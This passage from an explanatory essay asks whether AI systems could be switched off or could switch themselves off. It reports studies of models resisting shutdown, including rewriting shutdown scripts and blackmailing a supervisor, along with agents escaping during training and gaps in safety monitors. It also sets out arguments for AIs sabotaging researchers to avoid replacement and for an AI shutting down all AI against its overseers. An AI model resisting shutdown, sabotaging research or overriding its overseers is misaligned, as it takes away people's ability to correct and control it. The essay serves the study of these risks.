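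People might also restart an AI that had shut itself down, either to study it or because they missed its services. An AI whose goal was to stay off permanently would therefore have a reason to destroy its backups, and perhaps to harm or disable the people who might restore it. Conitzer describes several related dangers. Before shutting down, the AI might create other powerful AIs to make sure that its shutdown succeeded. It might delay while it changed the world to make its shutdown more certain, or blow up the world as a way of shutting down. It might also help similar AIs to shut down, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it.

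Developers could try to avoid this by narrowing the AI's goal to pressing this particular button quickly, regardless of what happens afterwards. But training doesn't reliably produce the goal developers intend. A model that has learned from years of training to complete every task might delay its own shutdown until it had achieved the second goal. A misaligned model might only appear to want shutdown during testing, and then ignore the button.

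So the tripwire protects much better against a system that turns out to be too powerful than against one that turns out to have the wrong goals. Conitzer presents it as an addition to other safety methods, and it looks reasonable in that role. If it fails because the AI never wanted to shut down, people are usually no worse off than without it, unless they trusted it and took more risks.

### The maths problems and the shutdown script

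Researchers can't determine from theory which goals today's models have, so they have tried switching them off. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known tests in 2025. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs. When instructed to allow itself to be shut down, it still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always accepted shutdown in the same conditions.

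Thorstad describes a larger version in which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models. Each model had a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

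A plain instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that shutdown took priority over the current task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again.

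Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disputes what these results mean. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, but no clear instruction about which mattered more. The DeepMind team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The model passed only if its very next step was to run the command that would shut it down.

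| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It should allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown came before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked every time for o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three models accepted shutdown in every run if they had already handed in their answers. The team concluded that confusion over the instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro also often treated the shutdown as a possible trick or part of the puzzle.

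This is good evidence against a fixed wish to live, but it fits the coffee argument rather well. That argument predicts that a system will resist shutdown until its task is done, but not afterward. A reader made a similar point in the comments on DeepMind's article, arguing that the models recognize that shutdown would hinder the task but, for now, give priority to explicit instructions. If so, clearer prompts can fix the problem, but only in the cases developers foresee. A member of the team replied that the results can be explained by a model just trying to finish its current task, and don't suggest that training has given it a general habit of protecting itself.

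In a more dramatic test by Anthropic, which Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Researchers ran tests of this kind on sixteen leading models, and many behaved harmfully when the researchers removed the milder options.

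*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, rates the evidence for self-preservation from this study and one other as positive but weak. The scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model might have treated them as a problem to solve. Some models also reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own. The tests involved a sudden crisis, so they don't show whether a model would protect itself quietly over months, for example by hiding its abilities.

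### How 2026 models respond

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to make the setting more ordinary. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cost-control system was about to stop a training run. The model could save the work and ask for more time, or disable the controls. In another, the model had to finish some analyses before the company shut down the model's virtual machine, and the shortcut was to tamper with the shutdown.

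Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, taking shortcuts in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The figures cover all seven shortcuts, some of which had nothing to do with shutdown, but they support the idea that models mostly break rules to finish a task when they see no permitted way to do it.

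The largest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), published in October. It takes a recording of an AI agent at work, inserts a request to stop, and lets a model respond as if the work were its own. The six requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must terminate. An AI has good reason to doubt such messages, because an attacker could have planted them, so the researchers gave each model a tool to check by digital signature whether the request came from its real operator.

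Seven models faced 63,000 of these tests. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on repairing software, 3.6% of those based on tasks in a command-line terminal, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' recorded sessions. The table gives the results for the terminal tasks. Its last column covers tests in which a fake request to stop was hidden in a file or database result that the model read while working, so stopping was the mistake.

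| Model | Didn't stop, could check the signature | Didn't stop, had no way to check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

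When models couldn't check whether a shutdown request was real, those that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to obey fake ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it couldn't check and none of those it could, which looks more like caution about strangers than resistance to its operator. An off switch that works through messages therefore needs a reliable way to prove who sent them. Otherwise, developers have to choose between an AI that ignores its operator and one that outsiders can stop with fake requests.

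In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the refusals came even after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but still asked to postpone it, because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. It treated the budget warning as a reason to work faster. Models that gave reasons mostly doubted the request, put the task first or said they had nearly finished. Many gave no reason and kept working, so a monitor that looked only for open refusals would miss them.

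Models might behave better when they recognise a test, but that is less of a worry for the developers' sessions, because two other AI models judged those transcripts to be about as realistic as transcripts of real use. However, all the tests involved programming, and the researchers blocked any commands the models tried to run after the request.

The models were also pursuing assigned tasks. A model with a hidden goal of its own might have much more to lose by stopping, and ShutdownMod wasn't designed to detect such a model. The tests began when the shutdown request arrived, so a model that had already persuaded its operator not to send one would have got a perfect score. None of them checked whether a model would shut itself down unasked because it had become dangerous.

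## What would it take to switch off every AI system?

An AI system that ignores a request to stop still needs chips and electricity, so whether anyone could switch off every AI system depends mostly on where the chips are and who can reach them. The answer is much the same whether a president, a company or an AI gives the order.

### Where AI runs

Researchers measure AI compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Hardware on this scale is hard to hide, partly because it uses so much power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses.

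Most AI chips are in the United States and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough for governments to declare to one another. But the other 1% would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 10,000 copies of a large model if each copy needed 16 of them.

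China's share is the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, but gives that figure with confidence only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Anyone closing Chinese data centres from an official list would probably miss some of the smuggled chips.

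Models are much easier to hide than data centres. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick and runs on a good home computer. The strongest open-weight models need much bigger machines, but many companies and universities have those.

### Three kinds of stopping

Switching off AI may mean halting training so that no stronger models appear, withdrawing the largest models from use, or stopping every copy of every model, including the ones on laptops.

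OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. It then resumed smaller runs but kept the largest planned one on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It paused again in September, after an agent in training got onto the internet, and resumed on 1 October. Existing models stayed in use, so the pauses did not reduce any danger the public already faced.

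Leading models have also been withdrawn before. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Access returned about two and a half weeks later.

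Stopping every copy has no precedent.

### Cutting off an agent

The narrowest method is to take away an agent's passwords, accounts and permissions, which its operator can do almost at once with little harm to anyone else. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. In September Nvidia launched Sentry, which is designed to quarantine straying agents at the hardware level, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*.

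Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may make the payment after the agent stops. Britain's NCSC therefore advises that operators may also have to cut an agent's network access and its link to the computers running its model.

An agent can also change models. It consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model its memory, instructions and tools. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. If OpenAI cuts the harness off, it can connect to a model from Anthropic, then Google, then a Chinese company. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would certainly work. But a harness can't do anything without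 a model, so if every provider cut it off, it would have to find one on a private machine.

### Stopping a company's servers

A developer can stop its own models much more thoroughly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that OpenAI has built for this. Before a model in OpenAI's research systems produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the task. The software stores permissions for a short time, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails or an intruder disables it, all requests are blocked until it recovers. Disabling Control Room therefore wouldn't help an agent keep running, but the agent might still find a way to run outside the system, and OpenAI keeps checking for that.

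People take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. On 27 June, weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call decided not to stop the test. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alarm after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

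OpenAI now tells responders to pause any activity that triggers an alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. It replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is encouraging, although OpenAI built the monitors knowing what had happened.

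A shutdown switch is also useless if nobody notices a reason to use it. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

If a developer wouldn't shut down its AI systems, the cloud companies that rent it computing power could cut it off. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from such companies. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it had stalled by September. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all stopped, most AI chips would keep running. Epoch AI estimates that the three were using less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

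### Limits built into chips

A regulator could reach more of those chips if each one needed a valid licence to work. In 2024, researchers from universities and industry proposed adding a small processor to AI chips to hold a digital certificate, which a regulator would have to renew periodically. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* says they also considered a remote off switch and chips that would disable themselves if tampered with. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar licence.

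If licences last 30 days and the regulator stops renewing them, every chip stops within 30 days, including chips in a data centre that no inspector has found. One-day licences would stop the chips much faster, but then a brief failure at the licensing office could stop AI everywhere. Hackers who got into that office could do the same on purpose, and a government could withhold licences to punish a rival or a critic.

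Chip licensing is more practical than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But a licensing rule would not cover most chips already in use. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and the old chips kept working, chips sold before the rule would provide 30% of total compute after one year and 9% after two. Existing versions of the licensing technology would also need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them, so chip licences can't help in an emergency next month.

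### Closing data centres

Shutting down a data centre needs no new technology. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a local shutdown could be "trivially easy", since someone can cut the power or the internet connection. The owner can do this quickly, but a government facing an unwilling owner would have to send people inside, because large data centres have backup power systems.

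The hard part would be closing enough data centres. If the United States closed every AI data centre on its territory, the remaining 28% of AI computing capacity would amount to about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using at the end of 2025. The many owners of these chips couldn't easily combine them, but there would still be plenty of capacity for running powerful models and some for training new ones. A worldwide closure would need an agreement between governments or the use of force.

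A hurried closure would also take down websites, payment systems and medical records, which the big cloud companies run alongside AI models. The companies could shut down only the AI chips if they had time and wanted to cooperate, but a government that cut the power to whole buildings would shut down everything in them. A closed data centre would still hold the models' weights, so somebody could start the models again.

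### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens human survival.

One option is a "hunter/killer" AI that would break into infected computers and remove the rogue system. A simpler program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue needed. The hunter would have an advantage because it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But the dilemma over how far to trust a defensive AI applies to the hunter too, and a built-in off switch might give the rogue a way to disable it. The hunter would also miss any computer it couldn't reach over a network. Vermeer thinks AI tools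 are more likely to work than the other options, but they are still highly speculative, so there is no good estimate of how fast they would work.

Breaking up the internet would stop the rogue from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. The table shows three ways to attempt it.

| Method | Who would have to act | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that the largest networks announce to one another | nearly all the backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States | traffic on smaller and private networks |
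| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 operators, nine of them American | most traffic for about a day, then anything that uses numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | thousands of people at hundreds of sites | satellite links, private cables and traffic within countries |

Shutting down the root servers looks the most practical, but a capable AI could get around this by storing the numerical addresses it needed. Physical disconnection would be more robust. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, although Vermeer doubts that anyone could disconnect everything in time. All three methods would leave each copy of the AI running wherever it was. People would then have to find those copies without the internet,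 while banks, emergency services and much of industry struggled to work.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin small electronic parts. The pulse would take effect almost instantly, but over a limited area. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

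The pulse might also do more damage to people than to the AI. Longer wires pick up more energy, so power lines are very vulnerable. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have shielding like this. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that using the pulse may not be a viable option.

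Before trying any of these, a government would have to be sure that an AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was behind the attack.

### What would people lose?

The June shutdown gives some idea of the disruption to expect. NDTV reports that companies had built AI models into customer support, software development and decision-making, and that India's IT firms were particularly exposed because they rely on American models to serve clients abroad. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors' models stayed available. A general shutdown would be more disruptive because it would remove these substitutes too.

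There is much less evidence about hospitals and power grids. A lot depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. Doctors who use AI to draft letters could go back to typing them. A hospital that relied on AI to read most of its scans and had let radiologists go would soon have a backlog, and some patients would be diagnosed too late. A grid operator could return to older forecasting software if it had kept the software and people who knew how to use it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so a sudden stop in one place could cause failures elsewhere.

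AI-written software would keep running, but companies would struggle to repair it if few of their staff understood it. Security might suffer sooner, because law-abiding organisations would give up the AI they use to find and fix flaws, while criminals could keep using models they had downloaded. A 99% complete shutdown could therefore leave people more exposed to misuse than a complete shutdown or none at all.

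The harm from a shutdown will probably grow as organisations let go of the people and older systems that AI has replaced. A shutdown that would be painful but bearable today could kill people in ten years.

### What is feasible now

Leading companies can halt training today, and OpenAI has shown that a company can do so and stay in business. Halting training worldwide is also technically feasible, because the strongest models require many chips in places that are hard to hide. Companies can withdraw their largest models within hours, as long as the weights haven't left their servers. The main thing missing for both steps is a decision to take them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* suggests American lawmakers were still arguing over that decision in the autumn.

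Nobody can stop every copy at present. Even RAND's last-resort measures would probably leave some running, and they would do so much harm that using them makes sense only if the alternative is worse.

Several preparations would make the first two kinds of shutdown more reliable. Every leading developer could have a system like Control Room, with staff who have practised using it and know they won't be punished for a false alarm. Governments could keep a register of large data centres and require licensed chips soon, since each year's delay adds millions of unlicensed ones. Hospitals and grid operators could rehearse working without AI, as many already do for power cuts. Vermeer also stresses planning with other countries, because coordinated local shutdowns would do far less damage than one country trying to act worldwide. None of these steps would recall a model people had already downloaded,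 so before releasing a model, developers have to decide whether it is safe for everyone to have.

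## Could an AI choose to shut down every AI system, itself included?

An AI that could reach most of the world's chips would still need a reason to switch them off, and another reason to switch itself off. People might order it to. An aligned AI might conclude that AI is too dangerous, or a misaligned one might treat other AIs as threats. Several AIs might also agree to shut down together.

| Route | What it needs | Would the AI switch itself off? |
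|---|---|---|
| People order it | an obedient AI with wide reach, and people with the authority to give the order | yes, if the order includes it |
| An aligned AI decides that AI is too dangerous | good judgement, and permission or power to overrule developers | only if it trusts people not to rebuild |
| A misaligned AI fears rivals and successors | a way to stop the others without harming itself | no |
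| Several AIs agree to stop | a way to check on one another, and goals that do better with no AI at all | only if all of them stop at once |

When people order the shutdown, the AI hardly chooses and is mainly a powerful tool. The difficult questions are who may use it and whether it will shut down every system, including itself. The peer-preservation experiments are a reason to doubt that it will.

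An aligned AI might decide on its own to shut down every AI system. In the off-switch game, a robot switches itself off if it thinks its plan will do more harm than good and has almost no faith in its owner's judgement. But shutting down other people's systems is a much larger step than abandoning a plan. An aligned AI, as defined here, stays within the limits its overseers set, so if it shut down the world's AI against their wishes, it would no longer be aligned, however good its reasons. It would need their permission, which makes this route not very different from being ordered to do it.

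AIs are also unlikely to agree to switch off because they would usually do better by dividing resources. In the earlier example of two systems competing for 100 data centres, one could expect 50 from a fight and the other 30. A split could give each of them more than that, while switching everything off would leave both with nothing. They would prefer a joint shutdown only if carrying on seemed worse than nothing by their own standards, perhaps because a war would destroy something they both cared about. Even then, the last system still running would have no rivals and could break the agreement by staying on. An agreement to stop improving would be easier to reach.

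### Why an AI might fear a better AI

Salib (2024), a law professor, makes the best-developed case for the misaligned route in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Salib argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI that is thinking of building one, because they don't depend on the builder being human. A capable system can have almost any goal, and whatever the goal is, the system has reason to gather resources and protect itself. Nobody knows how to reliably give it the right goal.

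Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel AI begins to dismantle the hardware the paperclip AI runs on, and destroys the paperclip AI when it tries to stop this.

The paperclip AI could try to avoid this by giving its successor the same goal. But if that goal is to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself, the successor would want to maximise its own output and would compete for the same metal. Salib expects goals like this to be common, because developers usually have to reward a system for what it does, not for what happens anywhere in the world.

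The two systems could instead share a single reward, so that neither gains at the other's expense. This fails if the first AI doesn't actually care about the reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were always scarce. They then moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests. The AI had learned to value keys, so it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

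In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting paperclips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a disaster. To pass on its own goals, the first AI would have to find them among the billions of numbers in its network. Human researchers face the same problem when they try to align an AI.

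Suppose the AI is deciding whether to improve itself and expects to achieve 40 units of its goal as it is. An improved version would achieve 90 units if it kept the same goal and none if it didn't. The AI should improve itself only if it thinks the new version has more than a 44% chance of keeping the goal.

### The order in which three abilities appear

According to Salib, whether a real AI would reason like this depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning the improved version with the AI's present goals. An AI could acquire these abilities in six possible orders, which the table groups by their results.

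| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk, then learns to improve and to align, in either order | waits until it can do both | low |
| Improves, recognises the risk, aligns | improves for a while, then stops until it can align | moderate |
| Improves, aligns, recognises the risk | improves without stopping | high |
| Aligns, then gains the other two, in either order | improves as soon as it can, without stopping | high |

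The danger is high in the bottom two rows because the successors are aligned with an AI that isn't aligned with people.

Salib thinks AI will probably recognise the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and learn to align its successors last, because each step is harder than the one before. To recognise the risk, a system needs only to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. To improve itself, it must also be very good at AI research. Alignment is harder still if most ways of building a stronger AI produce a misaligned one, because a researcher will then find many of those before finding a safe one. Human experience fits this order, since most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a small number can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

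Alignment might instead be easier than improvement. In that case, people would probably be about to solve alignment too, since they can already improve AI. Salib therefore finds most of the possibilities fairly reassuring.

From this he predicted in 2024 that AI progress would level off for a while at roughly human level, provided the AIs had any say in it. He expected them to hold back until they could align their successors, and he thought people would have a fair chance of solving that problem first.

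There is no sign of such a plateau. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic's stock market filing adds that each new Claude directly speeds up work on the next. AI can therefore speed up AI research even if no system has the goal of improving itself. This doesn't refute Salib's reasoning, because today's models work under instructions and may have no lasting goals to protect.

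People are the ones adding pauses to AI development. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can work on its successor without human involvement.

### Would fear be enough to stop it?

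Salib accepts that people could waste the opportunity by building superhuman AI themselves. This matters more than he allows, because it also changes the AI's incentives. Like a company, an AI in a race may take a risk that it would refuse if left alone. In the example above, the AI could stand still and get 40 units of its goal. If its developer is about to replace it with a model that has other goals, standing still might be worth only 5 units. The gamble is then worth taking if there is more than about a 6% chance that the AI's goal will survive.

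Its other choice is to hold people back. Salib suggests that a few capable AIs might do this together by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or producing results that lead nowhere. These AIs would have a motive that people lack, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A reader of Salib's shorter version doubted that this could be stable, and asked what would happen afterwards. Developers would probably investigate if their projects kept failing, and they would retrain or replace any model they caught sabotaging its successor. Over time, companies would keep the models that helped to build better ones, so the sabotage might not last long.

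Other readers thought an AI could improve itself in small, fairly safe steps, such as moving to faster chips or attaching a search engine. It could make copies of itself and delete them after each task, before their goals had time to drift. It could also keep backups and undo any change that went wrong. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform the AI's abilities. He also doubted that backups would help, since an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones.

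The readers seem to me to be right about the early steps, which is enough to cast doubt on a plateau at human level.

An AI could transform itself in steps. An unchanged copy could also hold the backups and decide whether to restore them, although the copy, like people, would then be supervising a system more capable than itself. But small risks add up over many steps; if each has a 2% chance of changing the AI's goals unnoticed, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 steps will do so.

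Restraint also works only if every actor holds back. Suppose 20 actors could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising that to 90% would require each actor to be 99.5% reliable. Salib replies that the first AIs able to improve themselves will be few. With only three, the chance that all hold back is 86%. Copies of one model may also make the same decision, and AIs might prove their intentions by showing one another their code. These advantages shrink as more such systems appear, and they don't restrain human laboratories. People might also build a narrow AI that is excellent at AI research but unaware of its own goals, so fear would not hold it back. Salib considers this a serious danger.

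*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because a smarter system can reach almost any goal more easily. They would correct whatever they saw as flaws, and they might see any concern for people as one. The two sides differ mainly over how hard an AI would find alignment. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short statement of Salib's argument, allows one exception, a misaligned agent that can solve alignment for itself. An AI better at research than any human might be such an agent.

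Even if Salib is right at every step, his argument gives an AI a reason to stop other AIs but not itself. An AI that makes paperclips and fears one that makes steel would want to switch off the steel AI and keep its own factory running, which leads towards a monopoly.

### The problem of the last system

Even if an AI managed to stop every other AI, it couldn't switch itself off and also guarantee that AI stayed off. The chips, stored weights, research papers and engineers would still be there, so people could start rebuilding the following week. If the AI stayed on to prevent this, one very powerful AI system would still be running. Once it was off, keeping AI off would depend on people, physical destruction or another machine.

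If the AI leaves people to guarantee that no one rebuilds AI, its shutdown only gives them time. They would have to agree on limits they couldn't agree on before. The shock might help, but they might also be furious about the damage and rebuild at once. Any agreement would also have to last, and one with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century.

Destroying the means to build AI would work for a while. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the chips used for AI last about five to seven years, and that only a few companies can carry out each step of making them. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that wrecked the leading factories and the existing chips might set the field back by years, but it would also cut off the supply of chips for many other machines. People would eventually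 rebuild the factories, knowing that AI was possible.

An AI that wanted a permanent end to AI would therefore have a reason to attack the people who knew how to make it. AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, because people run the power stations and factories it depends on. A reader objected that the AI could reduce this dependence in obvious ways. Even where the argument holds, it applies only to an AI that wants to survive. An AI whose goal was that no AI should ever run again would not be deterred by its own destruction. Conitzer's warning about an AI that harms the people who might restart it also applies to everyone who might build another. So a powerful AI with a sincere and unlimited wish to end all AI could be more dangerous than one that only wanted to make money.

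AI Impacts also considers an AI that kills everyone without first making sure it can maintain itself. The power would fail and every AI system would stop, even though no one, including the AI, had chosen to shut them all down.

The remaining possibility is a guardian, a limited AI that stays on only to find and stop dangerous AI projects. Its job is much narrower than running the world, so it might be easier to build safely than a friendly superintelligence. But it would have to catch any hidden project. As chips and methods improve, smaller projects become dangerous, so a guardian that never changes will fall behind. People would have to keep upgrading it or let it restrict more and more research.

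They would also have to decide who could switch the guardian off. If one government could, it could end the protection whenever it wanted, and if nobody could, a mistake in the guardian's goals would be permanent. Consensus-1, the treaty enforcer in *AI 2027*, kept the peace between two countries and later killed almost everyone in both. A compromise would be to give several governments a key each and require most of them to agree before switching the guardian off.

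A guardian wouldn't need to be intelligent for much of this work. Chips that stop unless officials renew their licences would do part of it with a very simple program, which couldn't scheme, be persuaded or grow. But this would cover only licensed chips, and it would still depend on human enforcement, because people would have to run the licensing office honestly for decades.

*Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, describes a less drastic idea from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This would require limiting the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know how to do that.

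An AI could therefore switch itself off permanently without doing terrible harm only if people wanted AI to stay off. If it could persuade them to want that, it would have little need to force a shutdown.

### Should an AI make this decision for people?

There is a serious case for letting an AI act on its own judgement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both prefer a slower pace that neither can bring about alone. An AI that stopped both would give them the slowdown they wanted. Most people never agreed to the race, so letting it continue isn't neutral either. And if an AI really did understand the danger better than anyone, waiting for permission could end every life on Earth.

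However, the model assumes that both firms agree about the danger, while real people disagree about it. Someone who shares LeCun's view of the risk would see a forced shutdown as itself a disaster. If hospitals and power grids depended on AI, some people would die as a result of the shutdown, and the AI would have made that choice for people without asking them.

An AI could also be mistaken about whether a shutdown is necessary. Suppose a forced shutdown is necessary in one of every hundred cases an AI considers. If the AI recognises 90% of real emergencies and wrongly sees one in 5% of the other cases, it will be right only about 15% of the time when it concludes that it must act.

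This objection isn't decisive, because the stakes are so unequal. With these numbers, acting is better than doing nothing if the catastrophe would be more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and human extinction would be far worse than that. But the AI could instead refuse to continue its work, explain what it has found and let people check. They may ignore the warning, but a refusal does little damage if the AI is wrong.

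Any permission to act alone would also extend to more than one AI. If 20 AIs each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to shut everything down, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. People also couldn't easily tell a sincere AI from a misaligned one that wanted its rivals gone, since both would give the same explanation. The sincere one would eventually switch itself off, but only after every other system had stopped.

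Developers' stated rules favour leaving the choice to people. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A Claude model that shut down the world's AI against its overseers' wishes would break that rule. The rule still allows Claude to refuse or to warn, since neither takes the decision away from people.

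### The dispute of November 2026

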